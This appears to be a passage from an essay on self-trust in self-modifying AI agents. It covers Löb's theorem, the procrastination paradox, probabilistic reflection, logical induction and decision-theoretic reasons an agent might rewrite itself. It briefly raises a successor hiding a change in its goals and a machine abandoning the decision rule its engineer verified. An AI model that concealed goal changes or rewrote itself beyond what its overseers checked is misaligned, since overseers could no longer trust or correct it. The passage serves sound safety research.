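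Alternatively, A could stay in charge and use B as an adviser. If B proved that thinning the trees was safe, it could send A the whole proof. A could check it line by line, which is usually much easier than finding it, and would then have its own proof. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder because an agent that lets another act on its own has to affirm in advance that every judgment the other might make will be correct. Keeping A in charge avoids this, but B can then act only as fast as A can check its proofs, and A's checker has to remain in place.

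This limitation may be acceptable for some software. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs be required to supply a proof with each modification, for an independent checker to verify. The program's users can trust the checker for their own reasons, so the checker does not have to prove itself sound. But a machine trying to replace the checker with one of equal logical strength would face Löb's theorem again.

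### Attempts to escape and what they cost

Loosening A's rule to accept any action that T proves acceptable would make every action acceptable. Suppose A counts an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. By this definition, if T proves an action acceptable, the action is acceptable. T can prove this, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable, including burning down the forest. This happens even though it looks as if any chain of such proofs must eventually end in a proof of safety.

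Weaver suggested a safer rule that solves the notebook problem. A may act on a statement if T proves it, if T proves that T proves it, and so on for any particular number of layers. Reading a theorem in a notebook adds one layer, which doesn't change what A does. But the rule doesn't help A approve B, because it requires a particular number of layers. A can prove that whatever B does will have a proof of safety with some number of layers, but can't determine that number in advance.

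A different approach is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be an ordinary system such as Peano arithmetic. T₁ has all of T₀'s axioms, plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same principle for T₁, and T₃ adds it for T₂. None of these systems proves its own soundness, but each proves the soundness of the one below it. Suppose the forest program starts with T₃ and the engineer offers it a series of improvements:

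| Stage | System in use | Next system it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | T₃ | T₂ |
| After a better storm model | T₂ | T₁ |
| After a better pest model | T₁ | T₀ |
| After a better fire model | T₀ | None on the ladder |

The program can approve three rewrites. If the engineer then offers a fourth that would make its backups slightly faster, the program can't use the same argument again and has to refuse. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories that starts at T₇ and runs out after seven rewrites.

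Starting with a higher-numbered system only delays the point at which the rewrites run out. A program could start with an infinitely high system that proves every numbered one sound, but its successor must use a particular numbered system, perhaps the millionth, and only finitely many rewrites can follow. Successors can also prove less mathematics. For example, Goodstein sequences are lists of numbers, generated by a simple rule, that may grow enormously but eventually fall to zero. Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches zero for any given starting number, but not for all starting numbers at once. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ can prove the general statement, so a program that moved down to T₀ would lose the ability to prove it.

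Herreshoff found a way to avoid running out of systems, known as Marcello's waterfall. It numbers the systems in the opposite direction, so that T₀ contains a principle of trust in T₁, T₁ contains one for T₂, and so on without end. The simplest form fails because the systems differ only in their numbering, so T₀ can prove that raising all the numbers by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ then proves its own soundness, which makes it inconsistent.

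Herreshoff's remedy was to make each Tₙ's principle of trust in the next system apply only if the number *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A computer can check this for any given *n*, so each agent can approve the next. But T₀ can't prove that the condition holds for every *n*, so it can't raise all the numbers in its proofs. Unfortunately, T₀ can prove that if the condition always held, T₀ would be inconsistent in the way just described, and from this it can prove that the condition fails for some *n*. An agent that relied on T₀ would therefore conclude that ZFC contains a contradiction, which almost no mathematician believes.

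Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound systems. Each system proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements, those saying that a condition a computer could check holds at every time. One such statement is that the AI never destroys the world, since a computer could in principle check this for any given time. Fallenstein and Soares show that some comparisons of expected utility also have this form, provided that a computer can calculate the utilities and the agent discounts later rewards steeply enough for their total to be finite. The agent still has to move to a new system at every step, even when it would prefer to keep its code unchanged.

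The other construction in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, parametric polymorphism, lets A and B use the same system. It adds a symbol *k* to T. This stands for some whole number, but the axioms don't settle which one. The principle of trust is:

*k* > 0 → (□φ(*k*) → φ(*k* − 1))

If *k* is above zero and T proves a statement about *k*, then the same statement is true of *k* − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the principle leads from a proof of a statement to that exact statement only if *k* is above zero, and T can't prove that it is.

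Suppose A and B may act only after proving that the forest will survive the next *k* steps. A knows that B will have such a proof, and infers that the forest will survive for *k* − 1 steps after B takes over. B takes over after one step, so if A's own step is safe, the forest will survive for *k* steps from now, which is what A has to prove. If *k* is zero, there is nothing to prove. The engineer can see that the axioms stay true whatever number *k* stands for, whether 10 or a billion, so she can conclude that the forest will survive for any number of steps.

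However, it is hard to say what *k* would mean to the agent, since nothing in the forest corresponds to it. The agent also can't fully trust a copy of itself. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes an agent that faces a difficult calculation and sees an exact copy, in the same situation, finish it and choose an action. Copying the choice would save time, but an agent that uses parametric polymorphism can't do this because it trusts copies only about later decisions, not the one it faces now.

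A reader of that summary thought the agent was right not to copy. If the agent took its own choice as proof of safety, someone could tell it that it was about to take some action, and it would conclude that the action was safe and take it. He argued that some particular version of the agent must do the checking. The summary's author answered by specifying that the copy had worked the problem out for itself. That restriction seems reasonable, but an agent would need some way to know it was met.

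### Putting a task off for ever

Too much self-trust can be as bad as too little. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone eventually presses a certain button. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, next time it will either press the button or have proved that the button will still get pressed later. Either way, it concludes, the button will get pressed, so it can wait. The same reasoning works at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

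Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. The agent reasons like a person who always plans to do a job tomorrow. Each successor relies on a later one to do the work, so none of them does it, even though the agent never becomes lazy or changes its goal.

An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory escapes the paradox because it meets the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that its successor's proofs are true, so it can't prove that waiting is safe, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that anyone who removes the obstacle must be careful not to bring back the paradox. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that Marcello's waterfall brings the paradox back.

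Fallenstein's sequence of sound systems avoids the procrastination paradox because its principle of trust covers claims that something holds at every time, not the claim that someone will press the button at some time. Parametric polymorphism avoids it too. If the agent has to prove that the button will get pressed within *k* steps, it can't rule out that *k* is zero, so it can't leave the job to a successor.

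The paradox arises partly because the agent doesn't care when the button gets pressed. Suppose pressing it today is worth 1, tomorrow 0.9, the day after 0.81, and so on. Even if the agent trusts its successor completely, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so it will press the button today. This discounting solves the example, but it makes the agent care less about the distant future, which its designers may not want. In conservation, for instance, it might be reasonable to count the extinction of a species as equally bad in any century.

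### Whether the obstacle matters for real machines

MIRI said in a reply published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that advanced machines "will almost certainly not be logic-based". It regarded formal proof as a starting point for a theory of how to reason reliably when one can't work out all the consequences of what one knows. Yudkowsky compared the work to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description falls far short of a real chess program, but someone who can't give it probably doesn't understand the problem.

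A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* objected that there could be billions of equally plausible ways to model a self-improving AI, so work on any one of them would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He wrote that one could as easily model it on the Chinese economy, which also improves itself. Yudkowsky answered that even a wrong formal model lets people state exactly what is wrong with it, and that a list of five important properties missing from his own would be progress. This is a good defence of exploratory research, but it doesn't show that the Löbian obstacle will affect the machines people eventually build.

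Engineers already prove things about programs without running into Löb's theorem. For example, they can prove that a loop will stop by showing that a counter falls by one on each pass and that the loop ends when the counter reaches zero. But such a proof depends on the details of the particular program. If A builds B, B builds C, and so on for a thousand generations, A can't study the details of the last program, which may follow principles A doesn't understand. A needs a general argument that each program will reason correctly about the next, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that kind of argument. An engineer who only has to check the next version may never face this problem.

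Limits on computing time don't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to systems that search only for proofs up to some length *k*. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version. The theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Each copy can read the other's code, and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that the other will cooperate. Such a proof would make both copies cooperate, so the claim that they will cooperate is true if it is provable. For a large enough *k*, Löb's theorem then implies that a short enough proof exists, so they cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem exactly how much longer the proof of the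 theorem's conclusion may have to be than the proof of its premise. The answer would indicate how much computing such a program needs.

Paul Christiano's objection is more fundamental. He thinks stable self-improvement is a special case of reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts one could in principle work out, such as the millionth digit of pi. In his article on Arbital, he proposes that an agent should treat its own judgments much as it treats the opinions of wise colleagues. If B concludes that thinning the trees is safe, that is strong evidence that it is, but new information could outweigh it.

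Christiano's approach also handles sentences that refer to the agent's own opinions. Let X be the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". An agent that discovers it has assigned X a probability of 49 per cent can see that X is true, so it changes its mind and believes X. It doesn't need a rule that its earlier opinion was correct. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties.

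Christiano also doubts that an AI would need the extreme confidence that makes proof attractive. Ten successive improvements of 30 per cent make a system almost 14 times as productive (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8). By then the system will be so much better at designing AI that its earlier work will be obsolete, so he thinks people should worry about tens of important changes, not billions. If each change carries a one in 1,000 risk, ten changes carry a total risk of about 1 per cent. Earlier versions could also monitor their successors, and he thinks an accidental bug is unlikely to subtly change a program's goal while leaving its behaviour looking almost normal.

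If he is right about the number of changes, the case for proof becomes much weaker, though a 1 per cent risk may still be too high if failure would be catastrophic. As machines improve, a goal might also change in ways that are harder to notice than an ordinary bug, particularly if the successor has a reason to hide the change.

Another worry is that if designers leave out some valid pattern of reasoning, the machine may regard it as a mistake and build successors that reject it too. Christiano replies that an effective reasoner will adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, just as people developed logic and mathematics to fit what they observed. This is convincing for arithmetic, where mistakes soon show up, but less so for reasoning about rare disasters, since a machine could predict everyday events accurately for years and still be badly wrong about a disaster.

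*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still counts this obstacle among the formal limits on self-improving systems, because it prevents a system from fully certifying its successor. The paper suggests settling for approximate trust over a limited period, and holds that such limits constrain self-improvement but don't rule it out. Christiano could accept most of this, since he never asked for complete certification.

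One might still object that the obstacle relies on the wrong notion of trust. People use arithmetic without first proving that it is sound, and it would be odd to say that they don't trust their own reasoning. On this view, A trusts B if it is prepared to use B's proofs as it uses its own. A and B can then trust each other, whichever system they share, without proving that the system is sound.

This describes well how one agent can rely on another's results, but A also has to decide whether to build B. Its original rule lets it build B only after proving that B's later actions will be safe, and that proof needs line 3. The engineer could let A assume that T is sound when making this decision. A could then approve a B that uses only T, but B would have weaker assumptions than A, as on the ladder. If B had the same additional assumption, A would have to trust the enlarged system, and Löb's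 theorem applies to that system too. The engineer could instead drop the requirement of proof and let A build B because reasoning like B's has worked well so far. A would then be relying on B much as people rely on arithmetic, but without the guarantee that made proof attractive.

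## Self-trust for agents that reason with probabilities

An agent that relies on a successor without a guarantee can use degrees of belief to decide how far to rely on it. The forest program might be 98 per cent confident that whatever B concludes about safety is true. It could then weigh the remaining risk against the benefit of faster forecasts, much as it weighs the risk of a storm. It could treat its own later conclusions the same way. But this requires beliefs about its own beliefs, and a similar kind of self-reference caused proof-based agents' problems with Löb's theorem.

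Armstrong argued in 2013 that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities. His argument replaces "T proves φ" with "my probability for φ is at least 0.9". In this version, an agent could establish "if my probability for φ is at least 0.9, φ is true" only if it could already establish φ. This fails when φ is 0 = 1. The agent can disprove 0 = 1, so it can also establish that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 0.9. The "if" part of the statement is therefore false, and logicians count a conditional with a false "if" part as true. The agent has established the conditional without believing that 0 = 1. A proof-based agent can't do the same, because it would have to prove T consistent.

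For an agent that reasons with probabilities, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step from "T proves φ" to "T proves that T proves φ". If the agent's probability for φ is at least 0.9, it can be certain that this probability is above any given number below 0.9, such as 0.8999, but perhaps not that it is at least 0.9, which the proof would require.

### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

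An agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities might contradict itself. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial way around this, found by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They showed that such a language can still contain a term for the probabilities of its own sentences.

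Let P(φ) be the probability the agent actually gives to φ, and let P('φ') be the agent's own term for that number. One would like the agent to know its probabilities perfectly:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the four researchers' paper, explains why this is impossible. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If the agent's probability for G is below 1, the agent must be certain that it is below 1. The agent is then certain of G, so the probability is 1, which is a contradiction. If the probability is 1, the agent is certain of G and therefore certain that the probability is below 1. The rule read from right to left then requires the probability to be below 1, which is also a contradiction.

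Weaker-looking rules can also lead to contradictions. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the rule that an agent that is certain of something is also certain of being certain of it. The paper uses a sentence much like G to derive a contradiction for an agent that is certain of what follows from that rule.

Christiano and his co-authors keep only half of the original rule:

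If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

This holds for every sentence φ, including sentences about P, and for all fractions a and b. If the agent's probability for rain is 0.62, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and between 0.6199 and 0.6201, but it doesn't have to be certain that it is exactly 0.62.

Let G be equivalent to "my probability for G is below 0.3". If the agent gave G a probability of 0.2, it would be certain that the figure was below 0.3, and so certain of G, which would make G's probability 1. If it gave G a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that G was false, which would make G's probability 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.3. At 0.3, the agent is certain that its probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it can't tell which side of 0.3 the figure is on. It gives a 30 per cent chance to the figure being slightly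 below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance to its being 0.3 or slightly above. This is consistent with giving G a probability of 0.3, because G is true only if the figure is below 0.3.

To stay consistent, the agent has to be very slightly wrong about its own probabilities. In the earlier case, where G is equivalent to "P('G') < 1", the agent assigns G a probability of 1. It is then certain that this probability is below 1, which is false, but it also knows that the probability is above 0.999 and every other fraction below 1.

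To show that some P obeys the rule for all sentences at once, the four researchers consider every coherent assignment of probabilities (one that obeys the laws of probability) that gives probability 1 to everything the agent's mathematical theory proves. Any such assignment, P′, may describe itself wrongly. For each P′, the researchers list every true statement that places one of its probabilities between two fractions. They then collect all the assignments under consideration that give probability 1 to everything on the list. If P′ belongs to its own collection, it describes itself correctly to any desired precision.

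For the sentence G with a threshold of 0.3, the collections look like this:

| P′ gives G | Assignments in the collection give G |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| More than 0.3 | 0 |

Only 0.3 appears in its own row. With infinitely many sentences, nobody can check this by hand, but a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection. The theorem applies because any mixture of two coherent assignments is also coherent, any mixture of two assignments in a collection is also in that collection, no collection is empty, and the space of assignments and the map from assignments to collections are closed in the required sense.

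Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the assignment. The forest program couldn't use one anyway, because P gives probability 1 to everything its theory proves. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a coherent assignment of this kind must give probability 1 to the correct output of every computation that ends. The program needs probabilities for B's conclusions because it hasn't had time to run B, but an agent with P's probabilities would already know the result of every run that ends.

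*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) finds limits even on describing such ideal reasoners. It studies probability functions for which the facts of arithmetic are fixed. Such a function cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic for every sentence. A definition can cover simple empirical sentences, but the prior it defines represents no uncertainty about arithmetic.

P also can't, without contradiction, assign probability 1 to the general claim that the rule holds for every sentence, although someone looking at P from outside can see that it does. A post on the Alignment Forum, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves something stronger. If P obeys the rule, it can't assign even a one in a billion probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a version of the rule stated in its own language. This rules out the plan that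 led to the post, which was to let an agent start with a small probability for its own reflection principle and then reason on the supposition that the principle was true. As with the soundness of T, the engineer can accept a general claim about her program that the program can't.

### A market in mathematical claims

A more realistic theory has to allow for an agent that hasn't finished thinking. Ordinary probability theory doesn't, because it requires an agent to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If this is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, since logicians count any truth as implied by any other, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit should put the chance at about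 10 per cent.

Their alternative treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents represents a probability of 0.4. Each day a slow, reliable process adds newly proved theorems to a list, and the agent sets new prices. Traders then buy and sell at those prices.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on ten shares that are now worth $10. Every later share adds another 50 cents of profit. The trader exploits the market because it never risked more than $5 and there is no limit to what it can gain.

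A trader can also do this without knowing which claims are true. Suppose the list contains a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares in each cost a total of $5 and are worth at least $10. The definition of exploitation therefore covers every combination of truth values that the theorems proved so far leave open. A trader exploits the market if, over all those combinations and all days, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not.

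An agent is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

A logical inductor can be built by an algorithm, whereas Kakutani's theorem proves that something exists without showing how to compute it. Each day, the algorithm includes more traders from a list of all the efficient ones, limits each to a budget, and merges them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Then it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whatever the truth turns out to be. The large trader's total gain can never reach $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on stays below 1 however many days pass. If any trader on the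 list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none of them can.

The search always succeeds because traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Suppose the sentence is "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader who bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would trade whatever the price was. If its orders have to change gradually, there must be a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues show that with a sentence like this for each day, that day's price for the sentence approaches 50 cents over time, too closely for any efficient trader to predict which side it will fall on. Requiring gradual orders plays the same role here as allowing a tiny error in P's knowledge of itself.

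Many useful properties follow from the criterion. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and nobody can prove this for all inputs, though one can prove it for any particular input by running the program to the end. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day *n* to the *n*th such claim approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the run would take a thousand years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might start trusting Srinivasa Ramanujan's new formulas without proof after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

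The forest program could come to trust B in the same way. If B quickly produced a list of safety claims, all of them provable, a logical inductor would eventually believe each new claim before checking it. Unlike the proof-based program, it would not need to prove in advance that B is sound. But the guarantee holds only if all of B's claims are provable, and a good record so far doesn't establish that.

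### Evidence of one's own consistency

A logical inductor that gets its theorems from Peano arithmetic can also come to trust Peano arithmetic. Let *f* be any rule for computing one number from another, however fast the results grow. On day *n*, the inductor considers the claim that no proof of a contradiction has *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols. If arithmetic is consistent, its probability for this claim approaches 1 as *n* increases. Each such claim is then provable, because one could in principle check every proof up to the given length. The inductor can therefore learn to predict these claims as it does other series of theorems. But its probability that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction never settles at 0 or 1.

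This kind of self-trust may be of little value, because a system's short proof that it contains no short contradictions can be evidence that it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so it can have a very short proof of this claim, while a consistent system may need a longer one. Suppose an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a system is consistent. She thinks that a consistent system has a 50 per cent chance of containing such a short proof and that an inconsistent one is certain to. If she finds one, her confidence should fall to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1), or about 82 per cent.

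The objection is correct about a system's proofs of its own reliability. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that their result is unimpressive on its own, because a program that treated every theory as consistent until someone found a contradiction would match it. They reply that a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If an efficient method generates a series of inconsistent theories, the probability the inductor assigns on day *n* to the *n*th theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to have found by then. The simpler program would keep treating those theories as consistent until someone found the contradictions.

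This reply makes the inductor's confidence more informative, because the inductor would often have reached a different conclusion about a bad theory. But Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the theory supplying the inductor's list of theorems is consistent. If it isn't, the list will eventually contain contradictory claims, and the guarantees no longer apply. An inductor that was uncertain whether its own list was sound therefore couldn't use those guarantees to resolve the doubt.

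### Trust in one's later beliefs

The results so far concern an agent's trust in a mathematical theory, but *Logical Induction* also includes theorems about an agent's trust in its own later opinions. One theorem is that a logical inductor's present probability for a sentence approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give that sentence on a later day. This is close to the averaging rule that Ines's year of study satisfied.

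The self-trust theorem is stronger. Let φₙ be the sentence under consideration on day *n*, *f*(*n*) a later day, and pₙ a probability. Eₙ is the agent's expectation on day *n*, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Iₙ is a number between 0 and 1 that records whether the agent's probability for φₙ on the later day will be above pₙ. It is 1 if that probability is clearly above pₙ, 0 if it isn't above, and in between if it is only just above. Then:

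Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Iₙ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Iₙ]

The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks towards zero as *n* increases. Ignoring borderline cases, one can divide both sides by the chance that the later probability is above p:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Suppose that each day the forest program considers a new fire simulation that would take months to run. Let φₙ be the claim that the *n*th simulation ends with the fire contained. On some late day, its probability for this is 0.4. It sees a 20 per cent chance that a month's further thought will make it more than 95 per cent confident. If the day is late enough for the error to be negligible, then:

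Chance of being above 0.95 later and the fire being contained: at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19
Chance that the fire is contained, given later confidence above 0.95: at least 0.19 / 0.2 = 0.95

The program now thinks containment unlikely, but it would accept a favourable later opinion if it learned of one. If the first figure is exactly 0.19, the remaining 0.4 − 0.19 = 0.21 is spread over the other 80 per cent of cases, so the chance of containment is about 26 per cent if the program's later confidence is not above 0.95.

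This has the same form as Dorst's Trust principle, with the agent's later probability in place of what the evidence supports. Dorst proposes Trust as a rule that a rational agent should follow. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a particular kind of agent comes to follow their version, because otherwise an efficient trader could exploit the agent.

The soft threshold is necessary because an agent shouldn't trust its later self about everything. Let φ be the sentence "on the later day my probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the agent learns that its later probability for φ will be at least 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false. But under a sharp version of the theorem, it would have to give φ a probability of at least 0.5. With the soft threshold, an agent that learns only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5 can give φ a probability of about 0.5, and one that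 learns it will be exactly 0.5 can still reject φ.

The theorem covers only the later opinions of the same process, and only in the limit. It doesn't bound the error on day 1,000 or day 1,000,000. If a market meets the criterion, it would still do so after someone replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense, because a finite stretch of bad prices can't give a trader unlimited profits.

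Waiting for the prices to become reliable doesn't solve this. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can work out in general how long the wait must be. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any target below $1, and give a day after which the sentence's price would stay above the target. One could then take an arbitrary sentence and search for a proof, while also checking whether its price ever failed to stay above a target after the day given. One of these searches would always succeed, so they would determine whether the sentence was provable, which no program can do for every sentence.

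The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues intend it as an ideal that scientists can relate practical methods to. It is valuable because it shows that an agent with limited computing power can reason about itself and trust its later opinions without contradiction. It doesn't show whether any machine people build will have this self-trust, or when the trust would be justified.

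The theorem about a logical inductor's trust in its later probabilities assumes that the algorithm runs correctly. It therefore doesn't help a program that suspects a fault in its own memory, which is in Amelia's position. The theorem also doesn't apply to a successor that sets its probabilities in some other way. The program would have to judge that successor's reliability from its track record, as Hardy did with Ramanujan.

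The method is even harder to apply to claims about value. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the sentences in the market don't have to be mathematical. They could, for example, describe the pixels of a webcam image, which the camera would then reveal. One could add the sentence "plants matter for their own sake", but some process would have to supply facts that bear on it, and the designer of that process would first have to settle the question that Ines and her colleague could not.

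The theorem also does not cover what the agent will want or do later. Suppose the forest program expects that by next year it will still forecast by the same method but will care only about timber. It would have good reason to believe its later self's forecast that thinning the trees would drive away the birds, but no reason to let that later self decide whether to thin them.

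## When an agent that maximises expected utility has no wish to rewrite itself

A logical inductor can trust its later beliefs, but before it leaves a decision to its later self, it also has to expect that self to choose well. Some decision rules give an agent a reason to replace them even when its values stay the same and it makes no mistakes. If the forest program used such a rule, it could have a reason to interfere with its later choices despite being sure that it will go on caring about birds and forecasting as well as ever.

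### A rule that recommends its own replacement

Skyrms's example of the psychologist and the two boxes is a form of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which box A visibly holds $1,000 and box B is closed. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B. Otherwise, B is empty.

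Causal decision theory rates acts by what they bring about. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in B, so a causal agent takes both boxes, which gives it $1,000 more than B alone. But the predictor usually sees this coming. On average, the two kinds of agent do as follows:

Those who take only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
Those who take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

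Suppose a machine that follows causal decision theory hears about the problem a day before the predictor studies its code. Rewriting itself to take only B would cause the predictor to fill the box. By the machine's own standard the rewrite is worth $979,000, so it should go ahead. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that if the machine missed this chance, it would still take both boxes and would afterwards regret using causal decision theory.

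Parfit's young Russian wanted to bind his later self because he expected his ideals to fade. The machine wants to bind its later self even though that self will want the same money and reason correctly from the same rule. The machine's earlier and later selves disagree because the rule evaluates an act by what it can still affect, and by the time the machine faces the boxes, it can no longer affect the prediction.

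A causal agent won't make a commitment just because making it would be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with a case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The agent would refuse to commit to not smoking, since that wouldn't change whether it has the lesion. But it would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor will respond to the commitment.

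*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a version with a copy in place of the predictor. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent learns that someone is about to copy it and make it play against the copy. If it rewrites itself first, the copy will inherit the change, so it should become a cooperator and get 2 instead of 1. If it can only rewrite itself after the copying, it will decline, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, even though the copy reasons the same way and will make the same choice.

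Soares and Fallenstein show that if such an agent rewrote itself to follow a better rule, it would fix the problem only for predictions and copies made after the rewrite. In their example, a researcher already has the agent's original code and has written a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse. It reasons that the researcher is working from its old code, which it can't change now, and that if the virus comes, paying will be cheaper than refusing. It therefore turns down the rewrite, and might even pay up to $49 million to avoid it. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus.

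In 1999 James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, argued that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that a rational person who comes away with less has done nothing wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems are unfair in this way. A predictor might pay only agents who always choose the alphabetically first option, which wouldn't make that a good way to choose. But Newcomb's predictor gives the money to anyone who will predictably take one box, however they reach that decision.

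Joyce could also say there is nothing wrong with an agent wanting to rewrite itself in return for some benefit, as the paperclip machine did when it adopted promise-keeping to get its steel on credit. This seems a fair defence of taking both boxes. It is less reassuring to an engineer who has checked that causal decision theory will make her machine behave safely, because the machine may stop following the theory as soon as it expects to meet a predictor.

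### Keeping commitments without making them

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls taking only B the ex ante optimal policy, meaning the one an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to. The theory is called updateless because the agent chooses by the probabilities it had before its latest observations.

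Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov described in the same year, shows how demanding this is for an agent. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. You know all this, and the coin has landed heads.

Before the toss: pay if heads = 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45; refuse = $0
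After heads: pay = −$10; refuse = $0

Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay once they have seen the coin, though before the toss they would have wanted to rewrite themselves. An updateless agent pays. It believes the coin landed heads and expects nothing in return, but it follows the plan that was best when both results were still possible.

Someone who has just lost $10 for the sake of a world that doesn't exist may doubt that paying was rational. The argument for paying must rest on how well the plan does across both results. For an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself, though, the important feature of UDT is that the agent carries out the plan it wanted beforehand.

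Committing in advance wouldn't protect the agent from the researcher who already had its code if it still reasoned causally about him. An updateless agent considers what to expect if its policy is to refuse. Since the researcher predicts policies accurately, it expects him not to release his virus.

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. His second, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy, which is a complete list of responses to everything the agent might observe. If *u* is the agent's utility and E is the expected value by its original probabilities, then:

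UDT 1.0: on observing *o*, take the action *a* with the highest E(*u* | I respond to *o* with *a*)
UDT 1.1: follow the policy π with the highest E(*u* | my policy is π)

Dai introduced the second version in 2010 because the first can fail to cooperate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate this in *Understanding Trust* with an agent that must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each.

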